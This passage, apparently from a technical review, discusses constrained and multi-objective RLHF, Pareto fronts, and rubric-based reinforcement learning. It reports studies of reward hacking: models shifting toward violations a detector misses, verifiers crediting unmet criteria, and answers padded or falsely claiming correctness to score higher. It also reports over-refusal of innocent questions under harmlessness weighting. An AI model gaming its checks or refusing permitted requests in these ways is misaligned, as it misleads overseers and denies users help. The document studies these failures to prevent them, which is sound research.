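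The proof covers several limits at once, each with its own multiplier, provided that some policy can stay strictly within all of them. Developers may not know whether such a policy exists. Suppose a model can respond to 20% of prompts only with a harmful answer or a refusal. If harmful answers and refusals must each stay below 5%, no policy can meet both limits, so the multipliers would keep growing and helpfulness would count for less and less.

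Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, avoid the chase by using a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is over the limit:

E[R] − λ · max(0, E[C] − d)

A policy that exceeds the limit by v incurs a penalty of λ·v. If the highest and lowest possible rewards differ by D, breaking the limit can raise the policy's reward by at most D, so the best policy exceeds the limit by no more than D/λ. In the earlier example D is 1.5, so a λ of 150 keeps the rate of harmful answers no more than one percentage point above the limit. The theorem in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses the largest absolute reward instead of D, which gives only half the necessary λ when rewards can be equally far above and below zero.

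This bound is cautious, since in the example any λ above 1.5 would hold harmful answers to exactly 5%. But with any λ below 1.5, the best policy would give a harmful answer every time, so setting the penalty too low gives no protection. In practice, Pandit and colleagues used a moderate fixed value. Human evaluators preferred their model in about 60% of comparisons, on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method also replaced the cost model, so we can't tell from this figure how much the fixed penalty contributed.

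A developer can also apply a limit without retraining the model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) samples several answers to a question and chooses the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. In the paper's theory, a higher λ never raises the average cost, so a developer can find the right value by repeatedly halving the search range on a small calibration set of prompts. The method improved the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness and came close to methods that retrain the model. However, the chosen λ may be wrong if users ask different kinds of questions from those in the calibration set.

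Most of these methods limit only the average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet even that limit. The paper's own method aims to meet the limit with high probability. All these guarantees apply to the measured cost, so they don't cover harm that the cost model misses.

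### When the check misses violations

Suppose a developer limits detected violations to 1 in every 100 answers. The model can commit 1.25 violations per 100 answers and still meet the limit if the detector catches 80% of them, or 5 if it catches 20%.

The problem is worse when the same limit covers violations that are easy to detect and others that are hard to detect. A medical grader might catch 80% of answers that recommend a dangerous dose, but only 20% of those that overlook a dangerous drug interaction. Suppose that either mistake raises the reward by 1, perhaps because the answer sounds more confident, and that the cost is 1 when the grader catches it. At a price of λ = 3, the average penalty is 2.4 for a dangerous dose and 0.6 for a missed interaction. Training then makes dangerous doses rarer and missed interactions more common. The price comes to rest at 5, where a missed interaction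 no longer brings any net gain:

| Per 100 answers | Dangerous doses | Missed interactions | Real violations | Detected violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3.4 |
| After training | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |

Detected violations fall by 71%, but the actual number of violations does not change. If missed interactions do more harm than wrong doses, patients are worse off. This example assumes that the model can learn either mistake equally easily and leaves out a drift penalty, which would slow the shift.

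*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that training penalizes a violation only when a reviewer or monitor notices it, so the model learns from an incomplete record of its behaviour. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) shows that rare random audits can deter violations if the evidence survives, the agent can't learn in advance when an audit will happen, and the penalty can be large.

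Setting a separate limit for each kind of violation would help. To allow one real violation of each kind per 100 answers, the developer would limit detected dangerous doses to 0.8 per 100 and detected missed interactions to 0.2. But the developer would need to know how often the grader catches each kind, which takes a better judge, such as a doctor who reviews a random sample. Catch rates can also change as the model's answers change. If the grader started catching only 10% of missed interactions, the same limit would allow two per 100 answers.

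Two checkers with the same overall accuracy can catch different shares of violations. The cost models in Safe RLHF classified between 85% and 96% of test answers correctly, and the one from the last round scored 86%. If half the test answers were harmful, that model could have missed anywhere from none of them, if all its errors were false alarms, to 28%, if all its errors were missed violations.

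False alarms also make a limit harder to meet. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and the limit is 1 flagged answer in 100, false alarms alone use up the limit, and the model can meet it only by avoiding some harmless answers too. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model rated a reply unsafe for telling a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick. They blame the cost model's sensitivity to alarming words, which can also let through harmful answers that avoid those words. They also blame training on comparisons, which raises the cost score of the worse of two answers even when both are safe. Five answers to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels.

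### Where the limit comes from

Some limits come from outside the training process. A hospital, for example, might decide what rate of dangerous advice it can tolerate. The developer must then convert that rate to a limit on the score used in training, which is difficult when the score comes from a learned model. In Safe RLHF, the safety labels define what a score of zero means, but an average of −3 doesn't correspond to any particular rate of harm. Safe RLHF also trained a new cost model for each round, so the same limit of −3 may have been stricter in one round than in the next.

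Without safety labels, reward scores have no fixed zero point. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, study how to maximize one group's reward while guaranteeing a minimum for another group. They point out that comparisons reveal only differences between answers. Adding 10 to every answer's score would leave all the comparisons unchanged, but it could turn a policy that fails the minimum into one that passes. A developer can avoid this by requiring an improvement over the starting model, but that is a different guarantee, and a weak one if the starting model served the second group badly. In either case, the guarantee covers the average over a known set of prompts, not each answer or new kinds of prompts.

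Other limits come from trial and error, as in the GPT-2 experiments, where the reference evaluation was automatic and cheap. When an objective is hard to check, trial and error may require experts. For example, a developer could train models with several limits, ask doctors to review a random sample of answers from each, and choose the limit that gives the best results. If the doctors find no violations in a sample of 300 answers, the developer can be 95% confident that the real violation rate is below 1%, assuming the doctors miss nothing. After choosing a limit, the developer should check it on a fresh sample, because the best of several results is probably partly due to luck.

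## Experiments that map the whole range of trade-offs

A developer who uses a weighted sum or a limit has to choose a balance between objectives before training. Other methods produce a range of policies, or one adjustable policy, so that the developer or user can choose after seeing the results. These methods show how much each choice reduces performance, but only on the objectives that somebody measures.

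### Dominance and the Pareto front

One policy dominates another if it scores at least as well on every measured objective and better on at least one. A policy is on the Pareto front if no available policy dominates it. Nobody knows the true front for a language model, so researchers compare the policies they have trained.

The simplest way to map a front is to train a separate model for each of many weightings, but this can miss part of it. Suppose three policies have average scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on helpfulness and harmlessness. None dominates another. With a weight of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, their totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the third policy never has the highest total. *ParetoHqD* (2025) points out that when a front curves inwards like this, only its endpoints can have the highest weighted score.

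A different formula, Chebyshev scalarization, can find the third policy. It picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score is smallest. If the ideal is (1, 1) and both weights are 1, the three policies' largest shortfalls are 1, 1 and 0.55, so the formula picks the third. According to *GaussianPSL* (2025), this rule can reach every point on a front of any shape, although the developer doesn't know in advance which point a given set of weights will produce.

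The problem also disappears if the system can choose between policies at random. Using each of the first two policies half the time gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which dominates the third. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) explain in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that free mixing removes the inward curves, so weighted sums can reach the whole front. But at equal weights, every mixture of the first two policies has a weighted sum of 0.5, so the sum doesn't favour an even mixture. A drift penalty breaks the tie in favour of the mixture closest to the starting model.

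Mixing is not always acceptable, because each user gets one answer rather than the average. A patient might prefer an assistant that is always mediocre to one that is thorough but dangerous half the time and safe but useless the other half.

### Averaging models trained on different rewards

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, reduced the number of training runs to one per objective. They trained copies of the same model, each on a single reward, and then averaged the copies' parameters (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts):

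parameters = (1 − λ) · parameters of model 1 + λ · parameters of model 2

The user can choose any λ from 0 to 1 without further training.

Averaging the weights of two networks tends to work when both started from the same pretrained model and have not moved far from it, but otherwise it could easily produce nonsense. For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ, where reward 1 is 1 − θ² and reward 2 is 1 − (θ − 1)². Training on reward 1 alone gives θ = 0 and scores of (1, 0), while training on reward 2 alone gives θ = 1 and scores of (0, 1). The averaged model has θ = 0.5 and scores 0.75 on both rewards, which is better than the 0.5 that choosing between the two models at random would give on average.

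Real models have billions of parameters, and a parameter that matters a lot for one reward may matter little for the other, so no single λ is best for all of them. Rame and colleagues used a simplified model with many parameters to calculate how much this can lower the score. If neither reward is more than twice as sensitive to any parameter as the other, the averaged model in an example like this one falls at most 0.03 short of the best equal-weight score. If one reward can be up to ten times as sensitive, the shortfall can reach 0.17.

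They tested the method on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, using one reward for the completeness of a summary and another for its factual accuracy. With two training runs, averaging produced a front close to the one from many weighted-sum runs. They scored each front by the area between it and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news articles, averaging scored 0.367 and weighted sums scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, averaging scored 1.176 and weighted sums scored 1.186. Averaging did worse when the rewards conflicted strongly. In image captioning, for example, training on METEOR lowered the other scores, and weighted-sum training gave a better front when METEOR was one of the two rewards.

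### Adding a second objective to preference training

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, still trained one model per weighting, but made each model cheaper. Their method extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on human comparisons without reinforcement learning. For each pair of answers, let d measure how far training has shifted the policy towards the preferred one. It is the logarithm of the factor by which that answer's probability has changed, minus the same logarithm for the rejected answer. DPO minimizes

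−log σ(β · d)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) and β is the strength of the drift penalty. The multi-objective version uses comparisons for one objective, such as helpfulness, and a reward model for the other, such as harmlessness:

−log σ((β · d − (1 − w) · m) / w)

Here w is the weight on helpfulness, and m is the preferred answer's harmlessness score minus the rejected answer's.

Suppose one answer is 1 point more helpful than another but 2 points less harmless. A 1-point lead in helpfulness means that 73% of people find that answer more helpful. Ordinary DPO on helpfulness would bring β · d to 1. With w at 0.5, the new loss is lowest on average when (β · d + 1) / 0.5 = 1, so β · d is −0.5. Training then favours the safer answer, even though most people found the other one more helpful. The value −0.5 is also the weighted sum of the two differences, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2). The method therefore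 has the same ideal solution and the same blind spots as weighted-sum RLHF.

On questions designed to draw out harmful answers, the method's front was at least as good as weighted-sum RLHF's, and each model took 4.0 GPU hours to train instead of 13.8. On long answers to factual questions, the front was better, and training took 9.4 GPU hours instead of 34.0. Weighted-sum RLHF did slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because refusing to answer is an easy way to be harmless, so reinforcement learning finds it quickly. All the evaluations were automatic.

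### One model with an adjustable balance

More recent methods train a single model that responds to a chosen balance. One of the strongest is LambdaMix, from Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*. It leaves the original model unchanged and adds one adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for each objective. For two objectives, each adapted layer of the network becomes

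original layer + c · (λ · adapter 1 + (1 − λ) · adapter 2)

where c is a constant. For each training update, the algorithm picks a value of λ, and the model with that mixture of adapters writes eight answers to each prompt. The algorithm scores every answer on both objectives, standardizes each score within its group as GDPO does, and adds the results with weights of λ and 1 − λ. It then updates both adapters. Training starts at λ = 0.5 and gradually includes more extreme values. Rewarded soups combines models that have never worked together, whereas LambdaMix trains its adapters in the mixtures that users will choose.

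Karouzos and Aletras compared fronts by hypervolume, the area a front covers above a reference point. With a reference point of (0, 0), a policy at (0.5, 0.8) covers 0.40. Adding a policy at (0.9, 0.4) increases the area to 0.56. The table gives hypervolumes for two tasks, one with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other with rewards for solving maths problems and following instructions about format or wording. The weighted-sum column shows the better of two sets of five models, one trained with GRPO and the other with GDPO. The routing method trains adapters separately and learns how to choose among them.

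| Task | Model | LambdaMix | Averaged adapters | Five weighted-sum models | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | Olmo 3 7B | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Maths with instructions | Olmo 3 7B | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
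| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

LambdaMix had the best front on all the Qwen models, and routing had the best on Olmo. LambdaMix used 32,000 sampled answers in training, compared with 160,000 for five weighted-sum models and 96,000 for routing. LambdaMix's hypervolume has a small built-in advantage over that of the weighted-sum models, because it is calculated from 11 settings and theirs from five. But on Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix at equal weights beat all ten weighted-sum models on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

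Some of this lead may not come from adjustable training. Karouzos and Aletras also trained the same two adapters on Qwen3.5-9B with λ fixed at 0.5, and the hypervolume on helpfulness and harmlessness was 0.82, more than halfway from the weighted-sum models to LambdaMix. But changing λ after training had little effect on that model. Its average helpfulness varied by 0.12 across the settings, compared with 1.93 for LambdaMix. *One Model for All* (2026) had also proposed a single model that follows stated preferences, but in Karouzos and Aletras's adaptation, its helpfulness varied by only 0.19.

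On a third task, the models rewrote online comments to hide personal details while keeping the wording. On Qwen3.5-9B, the standard version of LambdaMix did worse than averaged adapters, routing and the weighted-sum models. A version that did not standardize the two scores separately did better than all of them.

Lee and colleagues put the balance in the prompt instead, with instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". They trained Llama-2-7B on the weighted sum of objectives that each prompt specified. Their method, MAESTRO, keeps adjusting how often each balance appears in training, to focus on those the model currently handles worst. No fixed schedule worked well for every pair of objectives. Training mostly on roughly equal weights was good enough for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it left the model with almost no range of trade-offs between humour and helpfulness.

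MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 18.53 for rewarded soups and 101.94 for eleven weighted-sum runs. Its hypervolume for harmlessness and helpfulness was 10.6, compared with 8.8 for rewarded soups (on a different scale from the table). But training may not always be worth the compute. In *MATO* (2026), trained methods moved more smoothly between helpfulness and humour than methods that only steered an existing model, but their overall scores were generally lower.

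### When the front leaves out an objective

Suppose policy A scores 7 and 7 on two measured objectives and 9 on a third that nobody measures. Policy B scores 7.2, 7.1 and 3. B dominates A on the measured objectives, so A is no longer on the Pareto front and the developer may delete it. If all three objectives were measured, neither policy would dominate. If the first two count equally, A is the better policy as long as the third should get more than about 2.5% of the total weight.

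A larger hypervolume does not protect against this, because replacing A with B increases the hypervolume. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping policies that are only slightly behind the front and testing them with a reference evaluation before choosing one. B's leads of 0.2 and 0.1 over A may also just be measurement error.

To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to test how well policies on or just behind a front do on an objective not used in training. None of the language-model experiments above did this for a clearly separate objective such as honesty. Karouzos and Aletras, for example, measured only the two objectives they trained on.

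Rame and colleagues came closest, in their captioning experiments. They trained one model on BLEU, which measures how much of a caption's wording also appears in human captions, and another on ROUGE, which measures how much of the human wording the caption includes. Averages of the two models consistently scored better than the original two on other metrics. But those metrics also compare captions with human ones, so this was a much easier test than checking whether training for helpfulness had harmed honesty.

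To test for errors in checking, Lee and colleagues rescored their models' answers with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO still had the best front. Rewards-in-Context trains a model to produce answers with requested reward scores, but its front collapsed under the new reward models, which suggests that it had learned the quirks of the original ones.

The new scorers also exposed a fault that affected every method on one of the two datasets. When the prompt put most of the weight on harmlessness, the models refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness model rewarded these refusals, while the new one penalized them. A user who chose the "most harmless" end of that front would have got a less helpful model without the extra safety that the original scores indicated. But neither this test nor scoring answers twice with the same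 rubric can reveal an objective that was left out.

### Choosing and changing the balance later

A developer can learn more from even an incomplete front than from a single training run. On Qwen3.6-27B, moving LambdaMix from one end of its range to the other raised accuracy on the maths problems from 47% to 95% and lowered compliance with the instructions from 98% to 75%. A developer who had trained with only one weighting would not have known what scores other weightings could produce.

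A front can also show that there is little trade-off between two goals. Lee and colleagues found that their helpfulness and harmlessness models agreed on which of two answers was better only 26% of the time. Their scorers for summary quality and faithfulness to the original text agreed 44% of the time, which is close to chance. Even training a separate model for each weighting of these two summary goals produced only a narrow range of scores.

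These methods can also reduce the training needed when someone starts measuring a neglected objective. With an adjustable model, the developer can test every setting on the new measure without any training. If none is good enough, rewarded soups requires training only one more model, on the new reward, and adding it to the average. Weighted-sum training would take 55 more runs to cover every weighting in steps of 0.1, because two objectives have 11 possible weightings and three have 66. In the captioning experiments, adding a model for each new metric consistently widened the range of good trade-offs. A model that takes its balance from the prompt may not need retraining. When Lee and colleagues trained a model on harmlessness and helpfulness and then asked it to balance humour and helpfulness, it covered most of the range of a model trained for that pair.

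An adjustable model also lets users turn safety down. Karouzos and Aletras recommend that developers test the available settings for harmful answers and restrict those settings where necessary. Adjusting the model can recover a neglected objective only if the model still performs well on it at some setting. If training has lowered the model's score on that objective to 3 out of 10 at every setting, the developer has to return to an earlier model or train again with the objective in the reward.

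## Experiments with checklists that leave things out

Training with a rubric can do harm when the verifier makes errors or the rubric leaves out criteria. In experiments, a better verifier greatly reduced wrongly given credit, but much of the damage from missing criteria remained.

Developers use rubrics for questions that have no answer key. Two good replies to the parent of the feverish baby might have almost no sentences in common, and each might be strong in some respects and weak in others. A single grade doesn't show those differences. A rubric replaces it with a series of yes-or-no questions, so the developer can see which ones a reply failed.

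*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud and colleagues at the company Scale AI, uses this version of the reward:

reward = (weight of wanted features present + weight of unwanted features absent) / total weight

The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used for training had only positive weights, so the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Suppose a rubric for the fever question gives 5 points for sending the baby to a doctor today, 3 for listing emergency signs, 1 for mentioning fluids and 3 for not recommending aspirin. An answer that meets every criterion except the first gets (3 + 1 + 3) / 12, or 0.58. It would get the same score if it were ten pages long or contained a false claim about vaccines, because no criterion covers either fault.

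### Credit for criteria the answer does not meet

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large machine-written collection. In each field they trained once with a weak verifier and once with a strong one, keeping everything else the same. They compared both verifiers with a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields but costs much more to run. The weak verifier mostly erred by passing criteria it should have failed. In science it wrongly passed 19.8% of criteria and wrongly failed 4.4%.

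Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria that the training verifier had just started to credit were rejected by all three panel judges. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in medicine under the weak verifier, so using a larger model did not solve the problem.

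Part of the rise may reflect a shortage of real improvements, since wrong credits then make up a larger share of the new ones. But quality also fell. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak verifier improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. The weak verifier's model still ended well above its starting point, so it lost only part of its progress to the faulty credit.

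The verifiers wrongly gave credit in three ways, which were about equally common. Sometimes the answer met only part of a criterion, such as naming two symptoms when the criterion required three. Sometimes the verifier inferred a statement that was not in the answer. In the remaining cases, it accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both.

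*MetaRubric* tested this more directly by taking 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training and having GPT-5.5 delete everything that met that criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes an even simpler trick, in which answers get high scores from a judge just by claiming to be correct.

The panel is a better reference than either verifier only if it judges more accurately. Medical and science experts graded about 3,200 criteria in each field, and the panel's three members agreed with them no more than the strong verifier did. All four models scored about 80 on a 100-point measure of agreement, while the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. These scores support the conclusion that GPT-4o-mini is a worse judge, but they don't show which is right when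 the panel and the strong verifier disagree.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal for developers who can't afford such a panel at every checkpoint. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training verifier's score didn't reveal this peak, because it kept rising almost to the end, even when the verifier was weak. But the gap can only show whether the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it would miss an objective that the rubric omits.

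### A better verifier with the same rubric

To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong verifier and compared its answers with the original model's. The three panel models judged each pair twice, once with the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

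| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

This may be because 90.2% of the rubrics' total weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content, so an answer that failed all of those criteria could still score above 0.9. During training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. These results broadly fit Wang and Huang's prediction that a model neglects omitted objectives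 most.

The evidence for this mechanism is correlational. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the "contain this" criteria tended to be longer and include more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false hardly changed, so the model seems to have made more mistakes mainly by saying more. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the explanation properly by retraining with a different mix of criteria, and they ran each configuration only once.

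The instructions to the judges may also have enlarged the gap. Judges working without the rubric were told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These standards are reasonable for medical advice, but they penalize exactly the faults that this training produced.

On HealthBench questions, the same model's overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller drop to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults. But the model never trained on those rubrics, and the judges gave this rating without seeing them, so the difference probably comes from the questions.

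The stronger verifier reduced the loss in overall quality, but neither model trained with it matched the original. Across the four runs, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. A developer who can afford the stronger verifier should use it.

Missing criteria don't fully explain why rubric training can make answers worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, ordinary rubric training lowered a four-billion-parameter model's score on physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0, averaged over three runs. The researchers then grouped the same training criteria, word for word, and gave credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group. This recovered a third of the loss.

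Grouping works because an easy criterion no longer earns much reward by itself. In the earlier example, a large increase in fluids reminders added 0.065 to the expected reward. If the reminder shares a group worth 0.2 with the triage decision, which the model gets right 5% of the time, the same increase adds only 0.0065, assuming the two are independent. The full method also gives each group a clause that cancels the group's credit if the answer has a serious failure, such as delaying urgent care. The model trained this way scored 36.8, still far below the untrained model, although its answers covered more of the rubrics' criteria.

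### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric is easier to exploit because the same tricks work at every training step. Many rubrics include a criterion such as "well-organized", so a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can earn that credit on thousands of questions. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random part of each rubric at every step, always keeping at least three criteria. It scores all the answers to a question with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable.

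Before GRPO standardizes the rewards, dropping criteria does not change which answers score best on average. It does add noise, most of all for answers whose lead comes from a single criterion. Suppose one answer is 4 points above its group's average because of one criterion worth 4 points, and another has the same lead from four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. The paper treats this as only a possible explanation for its results.

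The researchers trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. Late in training, the 8-billion-parameter model's reference score on science questions averaged 50.4% without dropout and 57.4% with about half the criteria dropped. On medical questions, the figures were 28.2% and 30.1%. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too few remained to cover what mattered. Another method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the sampled answers, also did worse than the ordinary rubric.

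Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the reference score had peaked at 67.5% without dropout and 69.8% with it, so stopping near the peak would have helped more than dropout did. Stopping at the right time requires a good judge, but the judge is needed only at occasional checkpoints.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups similarly worded criteria and drops them together. It beat ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the largest gain is doubtful. It comes from the only setting with two runs of each method, where ordinary dropout scored 23.1 in one run and 26.2 in the other. The paper compares only the later runs, and averaging both runs of each method reduces the gain to about 0.9.

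Dropout mainly helps against verifier errors that a policy can exploit repeatedly. It cannot make up for an objective that was never in the rubric.

### Making each quality compete separately

A rubric can mention a quality and still give it too little weight to matter. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on chat, science and medical questions and broke down the total score by quality. They sorted the chat criteria into instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. The total chat score kept rising while the score for communication style stopped improving. Within that category, scores for conciseness fell steadily. The model was listing irrelevant or repetitive material to meet more of the other criteria.

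The total is a weighted average of the scores for each quality, so a quality with many heavily weighted criteria dominates it. Xia and colleagues' repair standardizes each quality's score within the group of answers, as per-reward normalization does for separate rewards. It then takes an equal average of the qualities that the question's rubric covers, and standardizes the result again. In this invented example, content has nine times the weight of conciseness:

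| Answer | Content | Conciseness | Usual advantage | Advantage with separate competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, padded | 1.00 | 0 | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Mostly complete, concise | 0.75 | 1 | +0.39 | +1.31 |
| Mostly complete, padded | 0.75 | 0 | −0.39 | −1.31 |
| Half complete, concise | 0.50 | 1 | −1.36 | −0.54 |

The usual reward favours the complete but padded answer, while separate competition favours the concise one that covers most of the content. The last two rows show the risk of separate competition, which ranks an answer with half the content above one with three quarters of it because it ignores how much weight the rubric gives each quality. Ignoring the weights may suit a chatbot, but a developer of medical AI might not want style to count as much as safety.

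Xia and colleagues compared the methods on four tests, using the average score late in training:

| Test | Untrained | Ordinary rubric reward | Rubric Dropout (better of two rates) | Separate competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 61.8 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 60.7 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.4 | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 34.6 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.7 |

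Ordinary rubric training beat the untrained model in every test, so in these runs neglecting some qualities limited the gains but did not cancel them. Separate competition helped least in medicine, where the rubrics were already weighted most evenly. The GPQA Diamond result is useful because the questions are multiple choice, so the score doesn't depend on a judge's taste. But Xia and colleagues don't estimate how much scores vary between training runs.

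The total rubric score rose about as fast with separate competition as without it, which suggests that the method did more than slow training down. On the chat test, final answers were 13% shorter. Standardizing the scores was essential. When the researchers instead averaged the qualities' raw scores with equal weights, the chat result fell to 64.8, lower than with the ordinary rubric reward, because the qualities with the widest spread of scores dominated the average.

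### Filling gaps with a preference score

Balancing the qualities in a rubric does nothing for a quality that it omits, and each rubric in this experiment covered only two to five. Xia and colleagues therefore added a score from a reward model trained on general preferences, which may reflect qualities that nobody listed. To avoid counting the same merits twice, they removed the part of this score that the rubric already predicts. With one rubric quality, the calculation is

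leftover = (p − c·a) / √(1 − c²)

where a is the answer's standardized rubric score, p is its standardized preference score and c is the correlation between the two.

Suppose c is 0.6 and two answers both have a preference score of 1. One has a rubric score of 1, so its leftover is 0.5. The other has a rubric score of −1, so its leftover is 2. Adding the full preference score to the rubric score would give totals of 2 and 0, but adding the leftover gives 1.5 and 1. The reward model therefore has most influence where it disagrees with the rubric. With several qualities, the method removes both what they jointly predict and the overlap between them.

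On the chat test, Arena-Hard, the late average was 67.4 with the rubric reward, 77.1 with the preference score alone, 78.1 when the researchers added the two rewards, and 79.6 with this method. Most of the improvement over the rubric reward therefore came from using a preference score. Arena-Hard measures which answer a judge prefers, so it suits a reward model trained on preferences.

This method tries to make up for what the rubric leaves out, but the leftover can contain the reward model's biases as well as the missing qualities. If the reward model overrates confident answers and the rubric does not mention confidence, the method will keep that bias. Xia and colleagues tested it only on chat because they had no suitable preference model for science or medicine.

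### Revising the rubric during training

Rubrics can also become less useful as the policy improves. In *OPD Before RL*, after 600 steps of training one model, all eight answers got full rubric credit on 41.2% of questions, so the rubric gave GRPO no learning signal on those questions. *RARE* (2026) continued training from the same checkpoint twice, once with the old rubric and once with a revised one. The revised rubric's lead grew from 0.12 points after five steps to 0.79 after 20.

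*MetaRubric* changes both the scoring and the rubric. For each criterion, the judge gives separate scores for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion's credit is the lowest of the three, so an answer with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 gets 0.1. After each stage of training, *MetaRubric* gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often, within limits that keep minor criteria from overtaking major ones. A language model also rewords vague criteria. It might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The researchers keep a new wording only if it preserves the original requirement and brings the verifier's judgments closer to those of a reference panel on separate answers.

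Because of the last condition, rewording can correct verifier error but cannot add a missing objective. Two other parts of the reward penalize some faults whether or not the rubric mentions them. They limit the score of an answer that makes unsupported claims anywhere, and reduce it for irrelevance, incoherence or padding.

MetaRubric raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy score on the hardest HealthBench questions from 8.8 to 13.0. Ordinary GRPO raised it to 10.6, and Dr. GRPO, which changes only the training algorithm, raised it to 13.3. MetaRubric did better than Dr. GRPO in most other comparisons, but each result comes from one run. A model trained from the start on the final version of the rubric scored only 9.0, so the benefit may depend on revising the rubric as the policy changes.

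Changing the rubric also makes progress harder to measure, because a higher score may reflect an easier rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, suggests keeping general criteria such as factuality and safety fixed and revising only the detailed ones.

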